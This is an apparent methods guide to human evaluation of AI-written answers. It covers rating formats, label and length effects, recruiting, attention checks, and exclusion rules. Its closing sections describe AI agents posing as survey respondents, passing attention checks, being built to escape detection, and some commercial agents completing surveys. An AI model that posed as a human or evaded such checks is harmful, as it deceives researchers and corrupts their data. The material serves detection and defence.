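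*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, and the researchers compared only the resulting rankings. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, but the researchers report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they equalised the numbers. Comparisons therefore seem more reliable, but probably by less than CrowdRAG-25 suggests.

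One reason may be that people notice more when they see two texts together. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in translations. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67% of the time if they saw them side by side. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less, but it improved agreement only slightly and was worse at detecting subtle differences.

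Showing answers side by side is useful for measuring balance. A supporter who sees the congestion answer beside one that discusses poorer drivers will notice much more easily that the first leaves them out. But the congestion answer's score then depends on which answer appears next to it, and people who use these systems normally read one answer at a time.

Comparisons also lack a fixed scale, so the fairer of two answers may still be unfair. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparisons cannot show how paintings in one category rate against those in another. Likewise, comparisons could not show whether answers about the congestion charge are fairer than answers about rent control, so the example study needs single ratings.

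Near-ties are another difficulty. For about 20% of the pairs in CrowdRAG-25, raters failed to reach a majority on most of the seven questions. Three members of the research team then judged 30 of these pairs and could not agree either.

Comparisons are the better choice for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version of a system produces more readable text than the old one. Researchers would still have to turn the choices into scores, and they should vary which text comes first. Gienapp and colleagues showed more than a third of their pairs in both orders and found that agreement was about the same within each order as with the two combined. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, and it could miss a slight preference for the first text.

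In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators saw two responses together, in random order, and scored each one separately from 1 to 5. This gives each response a score on a fixed scale, but that score can still depend on the other response.

### Telling raters that a text is by AI

A label can affect ratings more than the text does. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers for *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. In one task, workers saw the introduction to a Wikipedia article beside a version rephrased by a language model and chose the more readable one. Without labels, 48.8% chose the human version, compared with 64.8% with correct labels and 31.6% when the researchers secretly swapped the labels. Workers could not tell which version was which without labels, and half of them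 guessed wrong.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much a label would affect ordinary ratings. Workers had to choose between two texts they found about equally good, so even a mild prejudice could determine their choice. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2024.

Results from studies of single texts are more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. The label made an article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Some of the earlier experiments the paper reviews found no significant effect on credibility or quality. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites a study in which readers found news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Fairness ratings may therefore be less sensitive to labels than trust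 ratings.

All the scored texts in the example study come from AI, so labelling every one as AI-written might lower the scores but should not favour any system. If the study also includes texts by people, such as the balanced answers that researchers write as a benchmark, a human byline on only those texts will give them an unfair advantage. The researchers should tell raters at the start that AI systems wrote most of the answers, and leave individual texts unlabelled.

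Researchers can measure how much labels affect their own raters by swapping the labels, as Zhu and colleagues did. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used the same method with literary texts. Some of its 556 participants read GPT-4's passages labelled as a human author's, and the human author's passages labelled as GPT-4's. Swapping labels deceives participants, so it belongs in a separate experiment with an explanation afterwards.

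### Length and formatting

CrowdRAG-25 also compared formats, with both the hired writers and GPT-4o writing every answer as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. The researchers converted the comparisons into grades from 1 to 6. Bulleted lists averaged 4.8 for being easy to follow, compared with 2.9 for essays and 2.8 for news articles. The formats did not differ significantly on how clearly they showed how different views fit together, the question closest to balance.

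If system B uses bullets and system A writes paragraphs, B could win on readability because of its layout. Developers who want to study the user's experience should keep the bullets, since B's users see them. To compare only the wording, they should ask every system for plain paragraphs rather than delete the bullets afterwards, which can leave disconnected fragments.

Length is harder to control. Zhu and colleagues told their models to match the length of the human texts, but the models' summaries still averaged 44 words, compared with 36 for the human texts. A strict limit can also change the content of an answer, as happened in the tests with 30-word answers on political questions.

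The researchers in the example study do not adjust length or formatting because they are studying how the systems normally behave. They show every text in the same typeface and column width, and remove system names and closing offers of further help. They also record each answer's word count and whether it has bullets or headings.

Suppose B scores 4.3 for readability and A scores 3.9, but 20 of B's 24 answers use bullets and only six of A's do. The researchers can compare A and B on bulleted and unbulleted answers separately. If B's lead disappears in both comparisons, layout is the likely explanation, although a few texts in each group are not enough to be sure. Adjusting balance scores for length requires more care. If an answer is longer because it includes the opponents' best argument, the adjustment would remove credit for a real merit.

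### Whose case comes first

A balanced answer still has to present one side first. If the arguments in favor nearly always come first, opponents may rate the answers lower than supporters do because their own arguments come second, and the researchers will not be able to separate this effect from other reasons for the difference.

Reordering the arguments in the systems' answers would mean rewriting them, since a passage that opens with "On the other hand" makes no sense at the start. The researchers can instead vary the questions they put to the systems. For 12 of the 24 topics, they ask whether the city should introduce the policy, and for the other 12, whether it should do without it. All three systems get the same wording on a given topic. The wording may not always change which case comes first, so the researchers also record the order in each answer. They can vary the rating question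 too, asking half the raters on each side about "the arguments for and against" and the other half about "the arguments against and for".

The researchers can use the practice text to test directly whether paragraph order affects ratings. They write a balanced answer on a topic outside the 24, with one self-contained paragraph for each side, and make two versions that differ only in the order of the paragraphs. Half the raters on each side see each version, so 36 people read their own side's case first and 36 read it second. If individual ratings vary by about one point, a difference between the two groups would have to be at least roughly half a point to stand out clearly.

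## Recruiting raters and catching careless ones

The example study depends on 72 people reading the texts. Each side's balance score for a text comes from only three raters, so one person who clicks through without reading supplies a third of that side's score on six texts.

### Choosing a platform

Mechanical Turk supplied the raters for much of the research on crowdsourced ratings, but the service closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

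Data from Mechanical Turk's last years show how much damage careless answers can do. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. Clear negative correlations appeared in 23 of the 27 pairs on Prolific and 21 on CloudResearch's Connect platform. On Mechanical Turk, 26 pairs had a clear positive correlation; for example, people who said they talked a lot were more likely to say they rarely talked.

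Random answers would have produced correlations near zero. But careless people often choose the same answer repeatedly, or switch between two neighbouring ones, so they give similar answers to opposite statements.

Choosing experienced workers did not help. Kay recruited 600 people who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, but 26 pairs still correlated positively. Approval rates mean little if researchers rarely reject bad work. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) cites an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more.

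The only pair without a clear positive correlation was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican". Kay suspects that people took more care with these statements partly because they thought the answers might qualify them for future studies. Studies of balance select people by their positions, so the recruiting survey should not reveal which positions are in short supply, or some people will claim to hold them.

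*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas et al., 2023) compared participants from five sources. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember earlier information than people from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a student pool. Kay reports that each good respondent in that study cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk, at the same base pay.

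Prolific and Connect are therefore sensible choices, but their reputations may not last. Kay sampled only 100 people from each, all on a single day in 2024, and Mechanical Turk's data was also much better once. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

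### Finding people on both sides

A balance study also needs enough people who disagree. Stray and colleagues recruited Americans on Prolific, which already had a record of their political affiliation. Their pilot studies had attracted too many liberals, so they set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. They paid $2.25 for about ten minutes, or $13.50 an hour. The liberal and moderate places filled within a few days. They then reopened the study to conservatives only and raised the pay to $3.00 to fill the rest.

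The quotas did not determine anyone's side on an issue. They only made it likely that both sides would have enough people.

Raising the pay for conservatives was practical, but it meant that some of them answered later and for more money than everyone else. If news on those later days had made people more suspicious of AI, conservatives would have seemed harder to please than they usually are. This would probably affect all the models' scores alike, so it matters more for the gap between the sides than for the ranking of models. A cleaner approach is to pay everyone the higher rate and release places to each group gradually, so that both finish at about the same time.

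Quotas also don't ensure that the people within each group are typical of it. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40. Conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than other conservatives, and may therefore give AI answers higher ratings.

Stray and colleagues removed 51 people, or 0.7% of the total. They looked for comments that were missing, pasted from one answer to another, nonsensical, or off topic. For some of the duplicate comments, they also considered Prolific's checks for bots and AI use. A language model flagged suspicious comments, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A two-minute minimum for the whole survey removed nobody, because Prolific had already rejected impossibly fast submissions.

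That 0.7% is far below Sulik's estimate. The participants may have been unusually careful, because having to write at least 60 characters about every answer discourages people who want to click through. The checks could also have missed people who skimmed the text and then wrote a plausible comment.

The example study can use similar quotas for its recruiting survey, which asks about all 24 questions. About 250 people should be enough for the 72 raters, the second group of 72 who answer the comprehension questions, and some spares. Liberals and conservatives will not divide neatly on congestion charges, so the researchers should check respondents' positions after the first hundred responses and adjust the quotas if one side is scarce.

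### Language, instructions and practice

Raters need to know the language well enough to judge a text in it. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk*, workers scored 200 human-written English stories on a scale of 1 to 5. Workers in English-speaking countries gave average coherence scores of 3.92 to 4.11 on three different days. Equally experienced workers elsewhere gave an average of 3.45.

Restricting a study by country only partly works, because people can disguise their location. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data. According to the Association for Psychological Science, his team showed these participants pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant ("brinjal" in India). The participants gave the Indian names 96% of the time. In video interviews, the team found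 that respondents who had seemed to be bots were people in other countries, some of whom spoke little English. Litman's company sells protection against such respondents, so it benefits from this finding, but the interviews are fairly direct evidence for it.

The example study should screen raters for basic English but not for strong reading skills. Its systems write for the general public, which includes many weak readers. If the researchers kept only people who did well on a difficult passage, the ratings would overstate how readable the public would find the texts. One or two very simple tasks, such as naming an object in a picture, would be enough.

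Researchers should also ask raters questions to check that they understand the instructions. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* calls these comprehension checks. They differ from comprehension questions that test whether readers understood a text. Prolific requires researchers to ask them at the start, keep the instructions available and allow at least two attempts. People who fail twice should leave the study, but researchers may not reject them. A suitable question for the example study is "If you disagree with an answer's conclusion, should you rate it as less fair?"

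Raters who know the rules still need practice with the scale. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* also describes three English teachers who rated the same stories and a set by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to start scoring consistently, but most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. A study with six texts per rater can't include 20 practice texts, but the labelled examples about school uniforms and the single practice text will help. Counterbalancing will spread the remaining inconsistency evenly over the three systems.

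Hiring experts like these cost only about 30% more than hiring crowd workers. Three ratings each of 200 stories cost $187.50 from the teachers and $144 from Mechanical Turk workers. The teachers also rated the human stories as clearly more coherent than GPT-2's (4.38 to 3.73), while the crowd workers barely distinguished the two when they saw only one kind of story. But teachers are poorly suited to judging how easy the general public finds a text, and three teachers could not represent both sides of 24 political questions.

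### Pay and workload

Paying raters per text rewards speed. The Mechanical Turk workers received $0.20 per story, which the researchers calculated as at least $14 an hour for people who took 50 to 55 seconds. One prolific worker typically took 13 seconds, which works out to about $55 an hour. A few workers also rated more than half the stories, so the scores depended heavily on them. Limiting each rater to six texts prevents this.

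According to Kay, Prolific requires at least $8.00 an hour and Connect $6.50, while Mechanical Turk's minimum was one cent per task. Sulik blames low pay and tedious surveys for much of the carelessness that researchers attribute to bots. He suggests that researchers take their own survey or ask an honest friend to try it.

The example study should take about 15 minutes, including the instructions and the practice text. At $13.50 an hour, each rater would receive $3.38, and paying all 72 would cost $243 before the platform's fees. The researchers should raise the pay if the pilot takes longer.

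### Instructed answers

Even well-paid raters sometimes get careless, so most studies include attention checks. The simplest is an instruction to choose a particular answer, such as "strongly disagree", which catches people who answer without reading the question. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that people who failed such checks were more likely to answer very fast, give identical answers and contradict themselves.

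However, passing an instructed-answer check shows only that a rater read one short instruction. The rater could still skim a 250-word text, and AI agents can pass the check too. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gordon and Cozzolino (2024) compared several kinds of check with other measures of attention. All the checks were related to attention, but the kind researchers use most was poor at distinguishing attentive from inattentive people.

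Attention checks that tell people which answer to choose also remove those who understand the instruction but refuse to follow it. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, estimate that 61% of those who failed did so deliberately. Some participants found the checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the question gave an understandable reason for the check. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, give an example of a check that first explains that the researchers want to be sure an attentive person is answering and not a computer program.

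Many more people fail badly designed checks, so a high failure rate may mean that the check is bad. In tests by the survey firm Morning Consult, 3% to 6% of people failed simple arithmetic or word-association questions, but 11% to 49% failed trick questions, such as whether they used a product that does not exist. More than half failed a check that told them to select one item, then to ignore that and select two others. The survey firm YouGov found that a line break in the question and the question's position in the survey both affected how many people passed.

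A variant uses a statement that no attentive person should agree with, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". This helps catch people who agree with everything. But when Curran and Hauser (2019) had people answer such questions aloud, some gave sensible reasons for "wrong" answers. Prolific therefore bars researchers from using such a statement if someone could justify an unexpected answer.

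The evidence is mostly reassuring for researchers who worry that attention checks change the answers to other questions. *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (Kung, Kwok and Brown, 2018) found no such effect on a management questionnaire in two studies with 816 people. In an experiment reported in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020), checks seemed to motivate people to answer more carefully. That could still make raters more careful than ordinary readers, so every rater should get the same checks.

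### Reverse-worded questions

Reverse-worded questions, such as the statement about bias that Stray and colleagues used, catch people who agree with everything or choose the same column throughout. In Kay's study, nearly half of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample tended to give matching answers to opposite statements, compared with about 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

The check wrongly removes people who overlook a "not" or who see no contradiction between the paired statements. Kay points out that a person may like to play it safe and still find danger exciting. Kay had originally included "I seldom feel blue" and "I am generally a happy person" as a pair of opposites, but they turned out to mean the same thing.

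This problem is worse for balance. A supporter of the congestion charge can call the congestion answer unfair but not biased against supporters without contradicting themselves, because the answer may be unfair to opponents. A rule that treated those two judgments as contradictory would remove the supporters who noticed that unfairness. A single reversed statement is therefore too weak a reason to remove anyone, although someone who gives contradictory answers about every text is probably not reading.

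### Deliberately damaged texts

Researchers can also plant a text that deserves a bad score. In *Play Favorites*, a study of language models that grade their own answers, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had trained raters employed by Amazon score answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt, answers with the words of each sentence in reverse order, and answers with up to a third of their characters missing. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark these down and had other people redo their work.

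This kind of check tests whether raters are doing the task itself, because they have to look at the text to pass. In the final data, raters handled the damaged answers correctly more than 97% of the time, partly because people who failed had been removed. The figure is also weak evidence of how well raters made harder judgments, since a rater can notice scrambled words without noticing a missing argument.

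When a damaged text is used as an attention check, the damage has to affect the quality being rated. Reversing the word order works for readability because it makes the text hard to read. Swapping in an off-topic answer, such as one about rent control under a question about congestion charges, doesn't work because that answer may still be easy to read. A careful rater could correctly rate it "very easy" and fail the check.

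It is hard to damage a text's balance in a way that every careful rater would mark down. Strong supporters of the congestion charge may honestly consider a text that insults its opponents fair, and removing those raters would make supporters as a group look more even-handed than they are. The example study should therefore use a damaged text only to check the readability ratings.

The damaged text should come after the sixth text, where a contrast effect can't distort any rating that counts.

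### Reading time

Very short completion times identify raters who could not have read the text. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* shows how common such raters were. Mechanical Turk's timings were misleading because workers opened several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the time between submissions instead. For one worker, the platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22 seconds.

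The researchers then removed every worker whose median time to read a story of up to 150 words and give it four ratings was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. In one batch of ratings of human-written stories, removing these workers raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but researchers have struggled to find a time that separates attentive people from inattentive ones (Rettig and Blom, 2024). A strict minimum time removes fast readers, and any minimum misses people who leave the page open while they do something else.

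A fixed minimum time would also penalize clear, short texts. Someone might read the 27-word congestion answer in seven seconds, while a dense 250-word answer could take more than a minute. A 20-second minimum would discard many honest ratings of the short answer but catch few careless ratings of the long one. A maximum reading speed would work better. At 600 words a minute, which is too fast for careful reading, the minimum times would be about 3 seconds and 25 seconds. The researchers should apply the limit to each rater's median speed over all six texts, since a rater may give up on one text because it is hard to read.

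### Identical answers throughout

Many researchers remove people who "straightline", meaning they give the same answer to every question. In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) argue that this practice rests on a logical fallacy, because it assumes that people who straightline are careless just because careless people often straightline. Better questions can even increase straightlining, since someone with a consistent opinion should give the same answer to every question that measures it accurately.

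AI-written texts make this more likely. Current models usually write clearly, so a careful rater could easily choose "easy" for all six texts in the example study. If the researchers removed these raters, the readability scores would fall, because the remaining raters would be those who found fault with at least one text.

Identical ratings are more suspicious if they include the damaged text. A rater who read six clear answers and one with its words in reverse order would not find them all equally easy to read.

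### How many people a rule removes

Even a good check makes two kinds of error, and researchers have to decide which matters more. Suppose 15 of 100 raters are careless and choose at random among five options, so that they pass an instructed-answer check 20% of the time. The other 85 are attentive but fail 3% of the time. If the results of two checks are independent, the expected numbers are:

| Rule | Careless raters kept | Attentive raters lost | Careless share of those left |
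|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 15 | 0 | 15% |
| One check, remove anyone who fails | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| Two checks, remove anyone who fails either | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| Two checks, remove only those who fail both | 5.4 | Under 0.1 | 6.0% |

The strict rule keeps only raters who pass both checks. A careless rater does this 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so on average 0.6 of the 15 careless raters stay. An attentive rater passes both 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of the time, so the study loses 5.9% of the 85 attentive raters, or 5.0 on average. The lenient rule removes only raters who fail both checks. A careless rater does this 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so on average 36% of the 15 stay.

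If careless raters answer at random, they shrink the measured difference between systems. A true gap of 0.40 points would appear as 0.34 with no checks, 0.38 under the lenient rule and almost exactly 0.40 under the strict one. The lenient rule leaves the gap only 0.02 points too small and excludes almost no attentive raters.

In practice, failures on the two checks are correlated. A careless rater who always chooses "agree" will pass both checks if both ask for "agree", so the checks should ask for different answers. An attentive rater who resents one check may also refuse the other. If the same 3% refused both, the lenient rule would remove all 2.6 of these attentive raters.

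Prolific's payment policy is similar to the lenient rule. In studies of five minutes or more, researchers can reject someone only for failing at least two checks, which must be instructed answers or nonsensical statements. Researchers can still pay people and leave their ratings out of the analysis, which is the right way to treat those who fail on reading speed or the damaged text.

### Why the rules come first

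Researchers should write the exclusion rules before they see any ratings, because the choice of rule can change the result. The time filter in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* moved one average by 0.41 points, more than many differences between systems. Suppose system A leads B by 0.05 points with no filter, 0.15 with a 20-second limit and 0.30 with a 40-second limit. A team that hopes A will win can easily justify the 40-second limit. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the rules in advance or by reporting the scores with and without the exclusions.

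Gummer and colleagues found that removing inattentive people did not alter the main results of their survey. Exclusions are riskier when the texts themselves affect who pays attention.

*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains that removing inattentive people can bias even a randomised experiment if the outcome affects attention, or if something else, such as reading skill, affects both. Suppose 100 people read only system B's texts, which are hard. Sixty strong readers would rate them 4 for readability and 40 weak readers would rate them 2, for an average of 3.2. Half of the weak readers give up, start skimming and fail the attention check. Without them, the average is (60 × 4 + 20 × 2) ÷ 80 = 3.5. B therefore gains 0.3 points because its texts are hard, while system A gains nothing because its texts are easy enough that nobody gives up.

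The paper's remedy is to adjust for whatever affects both attention and the ratings. If the researchers had measured reading skill, they could weight the remaining weak readers back up to 40% of the total, which would bring the average back to 3.2. This only works if the weak readers who stayed gave the same ratings that those who gave up would have given, but those who stayed may well have found the texts easier.

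Balance ratings have a similar problem. A rater who opposes the congestion charge may be annoyed by the answer about it, stop cooperating, and fail the next check. Excluding that rater would remove one of the answer's harshest critics.

In the example study, every rater reads two texts from each of the three systems, so excluding someone removes the same number of ratings from each system. But B would still benefit if the people removed were the ones who found its texts hardest. The researchers therefore do most of the screening in the recruiting survey, before anyone has seen a text. They include two questions that tell people which answer to choose and give a reason, and they invite only people who get both right. They can be this strict because there are plenty of recruits and everyone is paid for the survey.

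People who were attentive in the recruiting survey may still be careless a few days later, so the main study needs its own lenient rule. The researchers exclude a rater only if the rater has a median reading speed above 600 words a minute *and* doesn't rate the damaged text "hard" or "very hard". A spare rater then reads the excluded rater's texts in the same order. The researchers also report how many supporters and opponents they excluded on each question, because a rule that removes far more people from one side may be excluding them for their opinions as well as for carelessness.

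## Raters who use AI, and AI agents that pose as raters

A rater could pass every check in the example study without forming an opinion of any text. A rater who pastes the congestion answer into a chatbot and clicks whatever it recommends will take long enough to pass the speed check, and will pass the scrambled-word check because the chatbot will rate that text as hard to read.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that researchers lump together three different things:

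- A person takes part in a study but asks a chatbot for help with some of the answers.
- A person gives an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, the link to one survey and lets it fill in everything.
- Agents hold accounts on a platform and take one survey after another with no person involved.

A rater needs no skill to ask a chatbot for answers, but an AI agent posing as a panel member needs a believable account history and has to keep passing the platform's identity and device checks for months.

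Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, treat occasional help from AI and full delegation to it as two ends of a continuum. They add that AI can change people's answers even when they don't use it during the study. For example, someone who reads chatbot prose all day may come to find it easier to read than other prose. Researchers should keep such ratings because they reflect the person's real opinion.

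### What AI ratings do to the scores

The most awkward result of raters using AI is that a model judges model text. Researchers use human ratings partly to check judge models, and that check means little if some raters have a model do the rating. Earlier judge models tended to favour text in their own style. The studies of raters described below did not test for this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose that people find systems A and B equally fair, but the raters' chatbots score B one point higher. B would then have a false lead of 0.01 points if chatbots produced 1% of the ratings, and 0.4 points if they produced 40%.

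AI answers are also more alike. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, had crowd workers summarise scientific abstracts and trained a classifier to identify summaries that a model had probably written. Those summaries scored 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the rest.

Uniform balance ratings hide the difference between the sides. In the invented ratings of the congestion answer, supporters averaged 3.3 and opponents 1.7. Suppose the supporter who gave it a 4 and the opponent who gave it a 1 had both asked the same chatbot and submitted its rating of 2. The averages would be 2.7 and 2.0, and the gap would fall from 1.7 points to 0.7. The raters would also seem to agree more, which would make the data look more reliable.

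### Whether agents are already in the panels

Sean Westwood, one of the political scientists behind the large study of perceived slant, built an AI agent to take surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which he published in PNAS in November 2025, reports that the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also handled reverse-worded questions correctly and kept its answers consistent with an assigned age, income and party. An agent in a balance study could therefore claim to oppose the congestion charge and then give the ratings a model predicts an opponent would give.

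Rothschild and colleagues reply that passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, which Westwood did not test. They also object that he withheld his code. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. Their main point is logically sound regardless, but it shows only that Westwood left open whether an AI agent could stay undetected in a managed panel.

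Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for the field test in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models because their answers were poor, whereas real chatbots that the team ran on the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

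Prolific paid for that study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not given them the tool. Westwood has also withheld the software that Prolific would need to check his claim.

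*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, and its data are published. The researchers put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to people on seven platforms, to commercial agents and to 211 people in person. Five of the tests separated people from agents well. Every commercial agent running on simple instructions failed at least one of these five, as did 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% on Prolific, 11% on Connect and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate, based on 200 people, was not clearly higher than the in-person rate, and some of the failures were probably people who had pasted text or looked things up.

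Zhang and colleagues also had experts build agents designed to escape detection. The tests caught all six agents built by designers who had not seen the tests. A seventh designer, who knew the tests in full, built an agent that passed the four tests the designer attempted. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run to earn a $1 payment.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and likewise found high-quality data on some platforms but not on others. Westwood is right about what agents can do, but the field measurements suggest that few agents were posing as people in the better panels when researchers looked. This is partly because a deceptive agent costs more to run than it earns, a protection that will weaken as models get cheaper.

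Odd response times are poor evidence that a rater is an AI agent. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested, based on odd response-time patterns, that bots might already be on Prolific. After Chetverikov disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), they conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the patterns were not enough to show that bots were there.

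Surveys that anyone can join are far more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire launched in September 2025, which the researchers planned to promote through professional and social media networks. It drew 32 responses in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. A balance study that is short of conservatives should not recruit more by posting its link on a conservative forum.

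### How many people get help

On the better platforms, people who ask a chatbot for help are more common than AI agents, but estimates vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy, and recorded suspected AI use when someone copied questions out and pasted text in, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) checked for pasted text and for answers with too few keystrokes. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions.

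| Study | When people took part | Platform and task | Share with suspected or observed AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 2023 | Prolific, summarising abstracts | About a third |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies with written answers | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, five-minute survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, same survey | 84% |
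| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | 1% |

Much of the variation in the Prolific estimates probably comes from differences in the tasks. Summarising an abstract is tedious, and a chatbot does it well. The 1% figure covers everything people did on Prolific, including many tasks where a chatbot would save no effort. It also excludes other chatbots, which three-quarters of the 408 people also used, but choosing weekly ChatGPT users raises the figure. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate for their survey could be from about 3% to 19%.

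The Prolific records show no increase in AI help over three years, but they end in February 2026. Help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and 21 of the 408 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. At a rate of 1%, the example study's 72 raters would include fewer than one who used AI, on average, and at 8% they would include about six.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI use. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, so it would include someone who saw one suspicious answer in five years.

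Of the 31 researchers in the survey who had seen AI use and had taken precautions, 61% relied on attention checks, which Westwood's agent almost always passed. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 treated very fast completion as a sign of AI. In Veselovsky and colleagues' task, people who admitted using AI were 22% faster. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, taking a median of ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. The reading-speed limit in the example study will therefore miss many AI users.

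### Requests, blocked pasting and typing records

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin told 50 people on Prolific that the study needed the real opinions of real people, and had them agree to work without AI. The number of suspected AI users fell from four to none, which could easily be chance. In a larger experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues with 720 workers, directly asking workers not to use AI reduced its use, but asking them to use their own words barely helped. Combining the direct request with showing the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%.

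The direct request also led workers to keep fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that people became wary of borrowing phrases. This effect should be smaller for raters who only click, since they don't write any text. Rilla and colleagues warn that dwelling on AI can also make participants suspicious.

Requests deter some agents too. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents 30 times each on two versions of the survey, one of which included the request. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 surveys without the request and none with it. Perplexity's agent completed 21 without it and 7 with it, and Google's Gemini refused them all. These figures will soon be out of date, and they don't apply to agents built to deceive.

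People who ignore a request not to use AI rarely face a penalty. Among submissions that researchers later approved or rejected for payment, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 that used AI even though the study's instructions prohibited it. The researchers approved and paid for all 60.

Blocking pasting had a larger effect but worse side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell from 84% to at least 28%. But 29% of the responses were useless (for example, just "yes" to an open question), and 14% arrived without the usual typing record, which suggests tampering. Prolific's participants might have reacted better. Blocking also removes the clearest evidence of AI use, so they recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

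Typing records were the best single test in Zhang and colleagues' survey. They flagged every commercial agent given simple instructions and none of the people tested in person. Researchers need to set the threshold carefully, because innocent copying is common. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of responses outside the blocked group involved at least one copy or paste. Typing records are also personal data, so researchers should tell participants about them in advance.

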